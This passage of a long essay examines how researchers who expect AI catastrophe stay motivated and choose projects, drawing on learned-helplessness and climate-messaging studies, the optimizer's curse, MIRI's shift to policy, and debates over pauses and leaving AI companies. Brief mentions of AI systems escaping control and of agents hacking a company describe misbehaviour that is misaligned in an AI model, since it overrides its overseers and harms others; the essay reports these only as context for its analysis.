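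The new theory also explains why the passivity usually fades within two or three days, whereas a learned belief should last longer. Five of the six worst-affected dogs in 1967 still failed every trial a week later, but by then they had also failed at the barrier itself. Most of the newer experiments used male rats, and *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the revision, argues that the evidence for it is still insufficient.

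The two theories suggest different remedies. If people learn helplessness, they need to correct a false belief. If passivity is the normal response to long stress, they may need experience of being in control, and a good argument may not be enough. *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* describes a recent experiment in which people who could control an unpleasant stimulus felt much less helpless than people who couldn't. Those with control still felt more helpless than people who had faced no stressor. Control reduced negative feelings only among women.

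Maier and Seligman's definition of control closely resembles the definition of marginal impact. An animal has control if the chance of an outcome when it acts differs from the chance when it doesn't. By that standard, a researcher who can raise humanity's chance of survival from 11.6% to 11.7% has some control, even though catastrophe will probably follow either way. But a dog finds out within seconds whether a jump has ended the shock, while the researcher may never find out whether the work made a difference. A researcher who wrongly feels helpless is therefore unlikely to learn otherwise from experience.

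None of these experiments tested whether a gloomy forecast affects people the way inescapable shocks affect dogs. Reading that p(doom) is 90% may be upsetting, but it differs from repeatedly trying to escape and failing. A campaigner who has spent years lobbying without success is a closer comparison.

### The belief that effort matters

Many psychologists explain effort with an expectancy-value account, in which people try harder the more they value a result and the more they expect trying to bring it about. Almost everyone values survival highly, so a pessimist's motivation depends mainly on how much they expect trying to help.

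*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme et al., 2025) distinguishes self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out an action, from response efficacy, the belief that the action will have an effect. Other researchers add societal efficacy, the belief that society can solve the problem. A campaigner might be confident of getting a meeting with a minister, doubt that it will change the minister's mind, and think that governments will fail to control AI whatever the minister does.

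A high p(doom) implies only that society will probably fail, so it is a mistake to conclude that a particular project is pointless. People seem to make a related mistake when they give to charity. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, asked 94 Swedish students whether they would donate some of the 70 kronor they had just earned. Students who read about one hungry child were willing to give 26.5 kronor on average. Those who read about two children, only one of whom would receive the money, were willing to give 20.2, or 24% less, although their money would have helped one child in either case. The researchers use the term pseudo-inefficacy for the way knowing about people one can't help makes helping others feel less worthwhile. However, the students who read about two children didn't know which one they would be helping, which may explain part of the drop.

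Later experiments removed the uncertainty but asked about feelings instead of money. In one, 543 Americans rated, from 0 to 100, the "warm glow" they would expect from helping a child. The average was 54.9 when the child was shown alone, 50.8 when shown with one other child they could not help, and 47.1 when shown with six.

The cause may be bad feelings rather than a calculation about the share of children saved. When the experimenters replaced the six other children with unpleasant but irrelevant pictures, such as one of a shark, the warm glow fell too. Neutral shapes did not reduce it. If feelings spill over in this way, a researcher who has just read a frightening forecast could lose interest in a project that is still as useful as before.

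This evidence is suggestive but weak. Only the experiment with 94 students asked about donations, and it used a procedure from a 2007 study whose best-known result has since failed to replicate. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records that one published in 2024 found no sign that people favour a single identified victim over victims described by statistics. *The elusive power of the individual victim* likewise found no difference between appeals focused on one victim and appeals focused on many. These null results concern a related effect, so they do not refute pseudo-inefficacy, but they are a reason to expect it to be smaller than the first experiments suggested.

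### What doom and hope do to climate action

Climate change is the best-studied case of people deciding whether to act against an expected disaster. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other message.

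The doom message did worse on a task that required effort. Participants could work through up to eight pages of numbers, and each finished page paid for planting a real tree. People who had read the doom message finished fewer pages than the control group, and none of the 11 messages increased the number of pages finished. Among people who doubted climate change, the doom message also reduced support for climate policies.

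Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that some messages may have made the problem look so overwhelming that planting trees seemed futile. Or participants may simply have become impatient, because the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete.

*Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025) tested the same messages on 3,055 people, using a task in which working and resting took the same time. In each round, participants could rest for ten seconds or spend those seconds clicking boxes to earn more money for a charity. Half the rounds benefited a climate charity and half a charity that feeds hungry people. The doom message increased how often people chose to work for the climate charity, relative to the food charity, by about 3%. It had no clear effect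 on the study's statistical estimate of motivation, which separates how much people dislike effort from how consistently they choose.

This result counts against the idea that frightening messages generally paralyse people. But the researchers excluded nearly half of the eligible participants, mostly for missing too many rounds. If the message had discouraged some people so much that they stopped paying attention, the analysis would have left them out.

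Hopeful messages don't have a large effect either. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which covers actions, intentions and support for policies. The table gives the effects of attempts to raise hope, in standard deviations.

| What the message or activity did | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|
| All kinds together | 0.08 |
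| Suggested that society could deal with climate change | 0.05, not statistically significant |
| Suggested that the reader could make a difference | 0.18, from two studies |
| Involved people in depth, for example in a simulation | 0.49, from two studies |
| Said that conditions could stay as they are if people act | −0.18, of borderline significance |

With an effect of 0.08, the average person who received a hopeful message would be more engaged than about 53% of people who did not. The larger effect of 0.49 comes from two studies without control groups. They measured the same people before and after the activity, so other changes during that time could have contributed.

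In surveys that measured hope without trying to change it, people who felt hopeful about taking action themselves were more engaged (a correlation of 0.40), while those who felt hopeful because they thought climate change was not a problem were less engaged (−0.40). The positive correlation doesn't show that hope causes action, since joining a campaign may itself make people hopeful. After Geiger and colleagues removed one outlier, the messages that raised hope most increased engagement no more than the others did. Hope may therefore be a by-product of whatever makes some messages work.

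A newer trial gives more support to messages about efficacy. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents. The most consistently effective one emphasised both that people can achieve something together and that climate action feels good, and it increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Stanford's *How to motivate collective action on climate* reports relative increases of 30% for raising public awareness and nearly 14% for political acts such as signing a petition. It also reports that appeals to guilt and anger did less well on average. Because the most effective approach combined two ideas, the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the evidence that action works.

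Telling people how much good an action does is not always the best way to motivate them. Sinclair and colleagues compared 17 approaches in a sample of 7,624 American adults, including several that explained how much good particular actions do. They found that the most effective approaches for getting people to share news articles emphasised why the news mattered to people they knew. The study measured intentions, which people often don't act on.

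Judging from these trials, telling people that society will cope seems to achieve very little, while showing them what they can do may achieve somewhat more. Someone with a high p(doom) can't honestly promise that humanity will survive, but can still describe what a project would change.

The lesson may not apply to people who already work on a problem full time. Most participants were members of the public or students, and many tests lasted only minutes. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* cites an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of people take part in grassroots climate advocacy or activism. Only one of the 46 studies that Geiger and colleagues combined looked at committed activists. Someone who has given up another career for AI safety may react to bad news very differently from someone deciding whether to share an article.

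There is little direct evidence about AI safety workers. In surveys, they have estimated how likely catastrophe is, but their answers show little about how those estimates affect their mood or work, and none of the experiments described here studied them as a group. The remaining evidence is mostly conflicting testimony. Yudkowsky called his goal of raising humanity's log odds "death with dignity", a phrase that Ladish found demotivating and depressing. A commenter on *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short defence of the idea, recommends that everyone try the outlook for an hour or two, but also says that many people in the field disliked Yudkowsky's essay and that some thought reading it could do harm.

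Even a good survey of current staff could mislead, because it would miss the people who had already left in despair. If 100 people joined the field, and 20 left in despair while the other 80 coped well, a survey of those 80 would suggest that despair was not a problem.

### Why chosen plans look better than they are

Wishful thinking, or judging something more likely because one wants it to happen, is harder to demonstrate than most people assume. In a 2007 review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found good evidence of it in simple games of chance, where people more often predict a card that would win them money, but much less evidence elsewhere.

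In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) asked American football fans to predict games every week for a season. The fans overrated their favourite teams, and they were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks, even though they saw the results and had an incentive to be accurate. People who work on AI risk care far more about the outcome than a fan does about a game, and they have no weekly results to check their predictions against.

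The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Asked how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they gave an average answer of 49 days, which was still too short. People tend to imagine the steps ahead of them and pay too little attention to how long similar work took in the past.

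A project that has to finish before advanced AI arrives can lose all its value by being late. Suppose its founders expect to need 34 months, but it overruns in the same proportion as the theses and takes 56. If there is a 2% chance each month that advanced AI arrives, the founders would calculate a 50% chance of finishing in time, but the real chance is 32%. Founders with a high p(doom) can make this error too, because people who are gloomy about the world can still be overconfident about their own timetable.

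Even unbiased people tend to overrate the project they choose. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose a funder considers ten projects that would each add 0.10 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. The funder's estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. The highest of ten such estimates will average about 0.18, because it belongs to whichever project the funder has overrated most. If the funder passed up a well-understood project worth 0.15 points for the apparent winner, the choice would lose 0.05 points.

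Estimates of AI projects are much less accurate than that, and their errors are often multiplicative. Suppose the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so that the base-ten logarithm of the error has a standard deviation of one. The best-looking of ten equally good projects will then typically appear about 30 times as good as it is, and the best-looking of a hundred about 290 times. Real projects differ in quality, which makes the exaggeration smaller because the top project will be partly good and partly lucky. But a pessimist who has rejected ninety-nine projects and found one that might save the world should still suspect that it stands out because they overestimated it more than the others.

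The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind, and to move the uncertain ones further. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions,

corrected estimate = m + (e − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where e is the original estimate, m is the average true value of such projects, τ is the standard deviation of their true values and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Take m and τ to be 0.05 percentage points each.

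| Project | Original estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.110 |
| Speculative | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.059 |

The speculative project looked much better, but after the correction it is worth little more than half as much as the established one. The method's weakness is that nobody knows m or τ for AI projects. A funder who sets both too low will dismiss an exceptional project.

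The optimizer's curse can also affect the choice of which danger to work on. Someone who compares many poorly understood threats and picks the one with the highest estimated risk has probably overestimated that risk. A person who chose AI safety this way therefore has a reason to lower their p(doom), unless they have already corrected for this.

### Whether pessimists see more clearly

Some pessimists think they see the world accurately while other people protect themselves with illusions. An experiment seemed to support them. Alloy and Abramson (1979), in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students*, asked students to choose whether to press a button, then judge how much control they had over a green light. In some versions they had none. Students who weren't depressed often thought they had some control, especially when the light came on frequently or won them money.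 Mildly depressed students judged more accurately, a pattern psychologists came to call depressive realism.

Later research has mostly weakened the finding. In a 2012 review of 75 studies with more than 7,000 participants, Michael Moore and David Fresco found a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations between people with and without depressive symptoms. Both groups were too positive on average, but those with symptoms were slightly less so.

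*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) repeated the control experiment with about 250 people recruited online and 134 students, and found depressive realism in neither group. Online participants with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control more, while symptoms made little difference among the students.

A task in which people have no control is also a poor test of realism, because anyone who habitually says they have no control will score perfectly on it. The same habit would lead them to miss control they do have. When choosing a project, missing a real chance to help can be as serious a mistake as imagining one that isn't there.

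Even if depressive realism had held up, it would have little bearing on AI forecasts. Judging how much control one has over a light takes different knowledge from forecasting whether companies can make superhuman systems safe, and many people with a high p(doom) are not depressed. The experiments don't justify trusting a forecast more because it is bleak, or less because the forecaster is unhappy.

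### Advice for staying motivated

The climate trials tested messages about hope and efficacy. People in AI safety base the remedies they recommend to one another on argument and personal experience rather than trials.

Yudkowsky suggests changing the goal. Instead of aiming for humanity to survive, which will probably not happen, a person aims to raise the odds that it does. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains the reasoning. People who see no decent chance of reaching their goal often do nothing, and to avoid this they can change their psychology, their beliefs or their goal. Learning not to be discouraged by long odds would be ideal but is very hard. Believing that some plan will probably work is easier, but one false belief tends to produce others. Changing the goal doesn't require changing the forecast, and it allows for partial success, because a person can raise the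 odds by a little or a lot.

The argument is plausible, and it avoids encouraging people with false hope. But a new goal can also distort choices. Averaging log odds can misrank projects, and people who think "I raised the odds" may overvalue their own part. Suppose two researchers apply for the same post, where one would multiply the odds of survival by 1.03 and the other by 1.02. If the weaker applicant gets the job, they may feel that they have raised the odds by 2%, but they have lowered them by about 1% compared with what would have happened otherwise, ignoring anything the stronger applicant achieves elsewhere.

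Research on control suggests that animals gain resilience from noticing that their actions work, but nobody can notice a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of survival. A person who adopts Yudkowsky's goal therefore probably also needs nearer goals that visibly succeed or fail, such as persuading a company to adopt a safety test. These nearer goals bring back some of the danger of overoptimism, because a person can easily enjoy counting the companies that have adopted the test and forget to ask whether it makes catastrophe less likely.

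A commenter defending the goal argues that people who find it harmful won't use it, and those who find it helpful will. This argument is reasonable for someone who tries it for an afternoon and feels worse, but less reassuring for someone who becomes discouraged slowly or can't stop thinking about an idea after reading it.

Ladish prefers to keep hope and give up only the belief that success is likely. Thinking about the very good future humanity could still have motivates him, and his advice to look for outs directs that hope towards action. This is close to the kind of hope that correlates with climate engagement (0.40), since it concerns what a person can do and doesn't deny the problem. But hopeful messages have small effects, which suggests that deciding to feel hopeful may not change much. Ladish also acknowledges that people's minds differ and that some may do better with Yudkowsky's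 version.

Many people let their mood follow the state of the world. In *Detach the grim-o-meter* (2015), Soares advises them to break that connection, because a person can accept that things are very bad without feeling terrible all the time. Someone whose mood tracked a p(doom) of 90% might be miserable for years, and the misery would not make any project work better. Ladish says he has followed this advice because his grimness wasn't helping him.

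The pseudo-inefficacy experiments give some reason to think that easing distress could help, since irrelevant bad feelings reduced the satisfaction people expected from doing good. But frightening climate messages made people readier to share information, so a person who stops feeling afraid may lose some motivation. They may also stop paying attention to the forecast and miss news that ought to change their plans.

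## What groups that expect catastrophe have chosen to work on

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has warned of extinction from AI for more than twenty years. It has dropped several plans in that time without giving up. Its reasons for changing course, and the arguments among other worried groups about their priorities, help identify the estimates people use to choose what to work on when they expect catastrophe.

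### MIRI's move from research to campaigning

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment research. In late 2020 Soares announced that the research programme MIRI had started in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 it made policy and communications its priorities.

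MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Politicians and the public had also taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

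MIRI's leaders expected catastrophe both before and after they moved from research to campaigning, so a high p(doom) can't explain the move. They had come to believe that a year of campaigning would raise the chance of survival more than a year of research would.

A dissenting MIRI staff member thought research was still what the organization did best. Over the next one to three years, this person expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from new regulation. A commenter on the announcement feared that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from doing technical research.

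Both objections concern MIRI's own marginal impact, which can differ from what would be best for the field as a whole. Suppose an hour of policy work is worth twice as much as an hour of research when equally able people do each. If MIRI's researchers are a third as good at policy as at research, an hour of their policy work is worth two thirds of an hour of their research. MIRI dealt with this partly by recruiting communications specialists and governance researchers, whom it was hiring at the end of 2024 after scaling back its alignment research (MIRI, 2024).

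Another reader asked why MIRI didn't work directly on making people smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should leave alignment to people with enhanced minds, perhaps produced by mind uploading (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). Others replied that uploading was decades away, while dangerous AI might be only years away. If so, uploading can help only after a long halt in AI development, and a group with few staff has good reason to work on the halt first. The reader's best counterargument was that the halt might be short, so somebody should train uploading researchers before it begins.

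### Why MIRI asks for a complete halt

MIRI aims to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gives two reasons for ignoring advice to be more diplomatic. Many other organisations already make a pragmatic case, and some of their staff privately agree with MIRI but tone down what they say in public, so MIRI thinks too few groups are giving blunt warnings. It also thinks that only the full message could persuade governments to take such a drastic step.

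People may neglect a method because it doesn't work, so neglect alone wouldn't justify the blunt approach. MIRI's case also depends on its belief that compromises achieve almost nothing. Suppose a blunt campaign has a 2% chance of winning a worldwide halt that would add 50 percentage points to the chance of survival, for an expected gain of 1 point. A diplomatic campaign with a 40% chance of winning a weaker law would be better if that law added more than 2.5 points. Greenblatt might well expect that much from a weaker law, since his plans assume that the risk of takeover falls with each step up in political will, but MIRI wouldn't, because it thinks nothing short of a shutdown will prevent the catastrophe.

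Under the same strategy, the communications team doesn't organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because neither suits its strengths and other groups are doing both. It also chose not to raise Yudkowsky's profile further, since his time and energy were already a bottleneck. The team does make a more modest request, for an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt AI development if governments later decide to.

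One critic who replied to the strategy put the chance of doom this century below 20% and guessed that several people at MIRI put it above 80% if there is no global pause. The critic complained that MIRI relies on analogies and rarely makes predictions testable before the catastrophe. The critic also expects AI to be very good for people alive today, so thinks MIRI's campaign is likely to do harm.

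Whether a halt is worthwhile depends directly on the level of risk because a halt, unlike most research projects, has large downsides even if AI would have turned out well. Suppose a halt would halve the risk of catastrophe, but the delay to AI's benefits and the burden of enforcement would be as bad as a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. Someone who puts the risk at 80% should strongly favor the halt, since it would cut the risk by 40 points. Someone who puts it at 20% should oppose the halt, since it would cut the risk by only 10.

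### What MIRI's campaign has achieved

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list, and interviews with the two of them drew millions of views. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

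These are measures of attention, and in its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It also said no one yet knew how far politicians' interest would turn into action. MIRI planned to hire someone to find out which arguments and kinds of communication work. The findings could be very valuable, because MIRI expected to spend $3.2 million of its roughly $8 million budget for 2026 on outreach. It set aside another $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance, though it still supported a small amount of alignment work.

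The survey at Soares's Harvard talk is a poor guide to how a sceptical legislator would respond, because the audience was already worried before the talk.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together these sums come to about twice the year's planned budget. Some donors clearly approve of the new strategy, but their donations aren't evidence that a halt has become more likely.

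MIRI has used its stronger position to reach people who don't yet care about extinction. In June, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) described a news service with daily updates. The service covers extinction but also jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content, and MIRI hopes readers who come for those subjects will then listen to the longer-term warning. MIRI also published an article in The Hill asking the US government to lead a global halt, and its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

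The governance team also wants to have a treaty ready if politicians ask for one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI applications. The draft is of little use unless governments become interested, but if they do, perhaps after an accident, it could save months. To answer the objection that China would never cooperate, MIRI has also compiled statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures, a collection it updated in October 2026.

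Political interest grew in 2026. In its newest posts, MIRI mentions calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. It also mentions a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic and a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped control, and those events might have produced the same calls without MIRI. A fair test of MIRI's influence would require some idea of what politicians and company staff would have thought if the book had never appeared, and nobody has a good way to find out.

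MIRI says on its website that its efforts over its first two decades failed to prevent the current emergency. That doesn't prove the early research was a bad choice, since even a long shot worth taking will usually fail.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released AI 2040: Plan A, which recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on AI 2027. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argues that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. Larsen wants development to take perhaps a decade rather than a year.

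Besides loss of control, the plan addresses the risks that governments will have too little time to make policy and that a few companies or countries will gain too much power. A delay could therefore appeal even to someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy. MIRI's draft agreement has no fixed end date and would last until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risks. Someone who doubts that 14 years are enough to solve alignment will prefer MIRI's version, although governments may find an open-ended ban harder to accept.

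A plan can be worth recommending even if governments will probably never adopt it. Suppose an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 70% to 20%, and a well-argued proposal raises the chance of an agreement from 5% to 5.5%. The proposal then adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of survival. If an agreement were 40% likely with or without the proposal, the proposal would add nothing. Vice President JD Vance has read AI 2027, so this kind of work can reach powerful people, but they still have to be persuaded to act.

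People worried about AI catastrophe have become more hopeful about a global pause. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote AI 2027, recalls that until about 2023 most of the AI safety community thought the chance of a pause was slim. After ChatGPT made the public aware of what AI might do, he writes, the community rightly put more effort into winning one. He still ranks a pause as the best outcome.

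Critics of a US–China deal question who could negotiate it. One commenter thought it would take a right-wing president with firm support from his own side and at least some trust from the left, and doubted that such a person would appear within the three or four years available. Another objection is that enforcing a long delay would concentrate political power, which some people fear more than they fear AI. This second objection is more serious because it implies that the campaign could do harm if it succeeded, while the first implies only that it is less likely to succeed.

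Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. If that is right, a deal that took three or four years to negotiate would probably come too late. Jurkovic concludes that most people in AI safety who don't do technical work should switch to projects that could produce results within 6 to 12 months. The options include persuading AI companies to slow down or pause without waiting for the government, and lobbying California to require them to.

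Jurkovic would lobby the federal government only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Lobbying might be an excellent use of the weeks after such a disaster, but it is a poor use of the next few months. This advice depends heavily on the early date. Someone who expects AI to take another ten years would lose a lot by abandoning treaty work for a campaign that has to succeed within a year.

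### What the summit's attendees would fund

In the February 2026 survey, people attending the Summit on Existential Security also said where resources should go. Their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe before 2100 was 25%. They ranked advocacy, policy and governance high. Technical safety research came tenth of 14 options, chosen by 15% of respondents, or about nine people if all 59 answered the question.

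The question was ambiguous, so the answers don't show that most of these leaders have given up on technical research. Some respondents may have named the work they consider most important, and others the work that most needs extra money. Someone who thinks technical research is essential could leave it out because it already gets more funding than anything else.

Suppose technical research is four times as important as advocacy but has ten times as many people. If returns grow with the logarithm of a field's size, one more person adds 2.5 times as much value in advocacy as in technical research. A respondent with these beliefs would rank technical research first in importance and advocacy first for new money, but would not want everyone already doing technical research to move to advocacy.

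Respondents who expected advanced AI sooner wanted more work on misaligned AI. This fits the view that dangers from AI's own goals are more urgent when there is little time to prepare. These respondents didn't necessarily want more technical research, since a treaty could also reduce the danger from misaligned systems. There were also only 59 respondents, so dividing them by when they expected advanced AI leaves small groups.

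The answers are best read as one well-informed circle's opinions about what is neglected. The memos attendees received beforehand may also have made their answers more alike. A funder using the ranking in 2027 would need to check whether others had already followed it, because an area can stop being neglected within a year.

### Leaving or staying at AI companies

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies. Alexander's essay, published at the end of that month, argues against a broader version of this advice, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under SURA, a company that fears catastrophe should stop its work whatever its rivals do, and worried employees should resign and warn the public.

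Alexander agrees that a global pause would be best. If nobody achieves one, his fallback, which he calls Plan C, is for the companies that take alignment seriously to stay ahead of their rivals, then pause together for as long as their lead lasts. They would spend that time on alignment research, with help from AI systems just short of superintelligence, and release a superintelligence at the last moment before a less careful company would. If safety-minded people leave these companies, their lead may be shorter and their alignment teams weaker.

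Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and the chance of survival is 80% with a pause and 30% under Plan C, the fallback. The overall chance of survival is then 35%. If a wave of resignations would cut the chance of survival under Plan C to 29%, the resignations are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a pause by more than about 1.8 percentage points. If they would cut it only to 29.9%, a rise of less than 0.2 points is enough. Alexander thinks resignations do little to make a pause more likely and could do a lot of damage to Plan C.

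The fallback's value depends on the length of the lead. Greenblatt's version assumes that a leading company is two to nine months ahead, while the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to be less than one month ahead. If the lead will be only a few weeks, the fallback is worth much less, so resignations that weaken it would do much less damage. CA23 accepts that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some rivals' safety practices, but still considers the strategy deeply flawed.

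Other critics think the fallback itself raises the risk. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the programmer Vitalik Buterin argues, with only medium confidence, that it is effectively the same as openly nationalistic racing, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys hurry to build something dangerous before anyone else does. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that advancing AI uses up time that everyone needs. If a careful company's progress pushes its rivals to go faster, its lead is smaller than it appears, and an employee who lengthens that lead may be making catastrophe more likely.

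Mowshowitz also argues that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself. For people who accept this, no estimate of marginal impact could justify staying in a job that advances AI. For others, the choice depends on whether their work makes catastrophe more or less likely and who would replace them if they left.

Suppose an employee's safety work averts 20 microdooms, but they cause 8 by helping the company move faster. If a replacement would speed up the company just as much but avert only 5, staying averts 15 on net. If the replacement would be equally good, staying achieves nothing, and the employee should go wherever else they can help. If the company couldn't replace the employee, staying averts 12 on net. But if the employee couldn't be replaced and the speed-up caused 30 microdooms instead of 8, staying would cause 10 on net.

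A call addressed to a whole profession changes these numbers, because a company can easily replace one safety researcher but may not be able to replace a hundred who leave together. A mass departure would slow the company more and attract more attention than a single resignation, but it would also leave fewer people inside to object to a reckless release.

In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest models. The report is evidence that the danger is high, but both sides of the dispute already believed that. An employee with these doubts could stay to argue against a release, or leave to avoid helping to build the next model. Knowing whether managers have ever delayed or changed a release because staff objected would help them decide.

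Evidence about public warnings would help too. Mowshowitz thinks that resigning and raising the alarm obviously works, and the calls for a slowdown did follow a well-publicised resignation, but they also followed the escapes of AI systems. A resignation just after such an incident may have far more effect than one at a quieter time, and later resignations may have less effect than the first.

Companies have options between stopping for good and carrying on. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its research on more capable models and move the staff to alignment and products. If its rivals didn't follow, it would resume. The company would keep its people and risk only part of its lead, so Alexander's strongest objection would be much weaker. Irving also doubts that companies would be easier to persuade if they only had to promise to pause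 when others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do.

Alexander and his critics agree on more than their essays suggest. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander repeats that he would most like a pause that includes governments and, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. Irving's proposal would test whether the second kind of pause is possible. If one company paused for three months and no rival responded, it would lose up to three months of its lead, which would be tolerable for a company nine months ahead but not for one only a month ahead.

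## Decision procedures compared

People who agree about the dangers of AI can still choose different projects, because they use different rules to turn their estimates into a decision. The researcher in the two-world example has 80% credence in the hard world and must choose between a broad project that would help a little in both worlds and a specialised one that would help only in the hard world. The specialised project would add 0.5 to the log odds of survival in the hard world, which raises the overall probability of survival by an expected 1.00 percentage points, compared with 0.66 for the broad project. If the specialised project added only 0.3, its expected gain would fall to about 0.55 points, less than the broad project's.

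The table shows which project the researcher would pick under seven rules.

| Rule | What the researcher needs | Choice if the effect is 0.5 | Choice if the effect is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Probabilities, and gains in every future | Specialised | Broad |
| Plan for the likeliest future | One forecast, and gains in that future | Specialised | Specialised |
| Plan only for winnable futures | A view on which futures are winnable, and gains there | Broad | Broad |
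| Minimise maximum regret | Gains in every future, but no probabilities | Broad | Broad |
| Find a robustly acceptable project | A range of probabilities and a minimum acceptable gain | Specialised | Broad |
| Divide resources among worldviews | A share for each worldview | Some of each | Some of each |
| Ignore tiny probabilities | A cut-off, then the same inputs as expected value | Specialised | Broad |

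### Expected value and two shortcuts

The researcher maximises expected value by weighting each project's gain in each world by that world's probability, then picking the project with the highest total. No other rule in the table does better on average if the estimates are right. But this rule needs many estimates, and a bad one can change the answer without anybody noticing.

Planning for the most likely future takes much less work. The researcher assumes the hard world is real and picks whatever helps most there. This happens to give the right answer with the original estimates. With an effect of 0.3, the researcher loses 0.12 points by ignoring the easier world, which provides about three quarters of the broad project's expected gain.

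Which future is most likely also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If the researcher splits the hard world into five equally likely versions, each has a probability of 16%. The easier world, at 20%, is now the most likely, and the choice switches to the broad project even though the researcher's beliefs haven't changed. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that governments shouldn't base their policies on a single forecast of AI progress through 2030.

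Planning only for winnable futures has the opposite fault. A researcher who ignores the hard world will choose the broad project and, on the original estimates, give up 0.34 points. In the hard world, the specialised project would raise the chance of survival from 2% to almost 3.3%, and the researcher thinks that world is four times as likely as the other. This shortcut is safe only when no available project could do much to improve survival in the futures it leaves out.

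### How easily a ranking reverses

The best choice depends on whether the specialised project's effect is 0.5 or 0.3, but nobody could say with confidence which it is. A sensitivity test shows how far each estimate can move before the ranking changes.

| Estimate | Original value | The broad project becomes better if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised project's effect on the log odds | 0.5 | below 0.36 |
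| Broad project's effect on the log odds | 0.1 | above 0.15 |
| Credence in the easier world | 20% | above 30% |
| Chance of survival in the hard world | 2% | below 1.2% |

Several small errors can together reverse the ranking of the two projects. If the specialised project's effect is 0.42 and the credence in the easier world is 25%, the broad project is slightly better, although neither figure alone would be enough to change the ranking.

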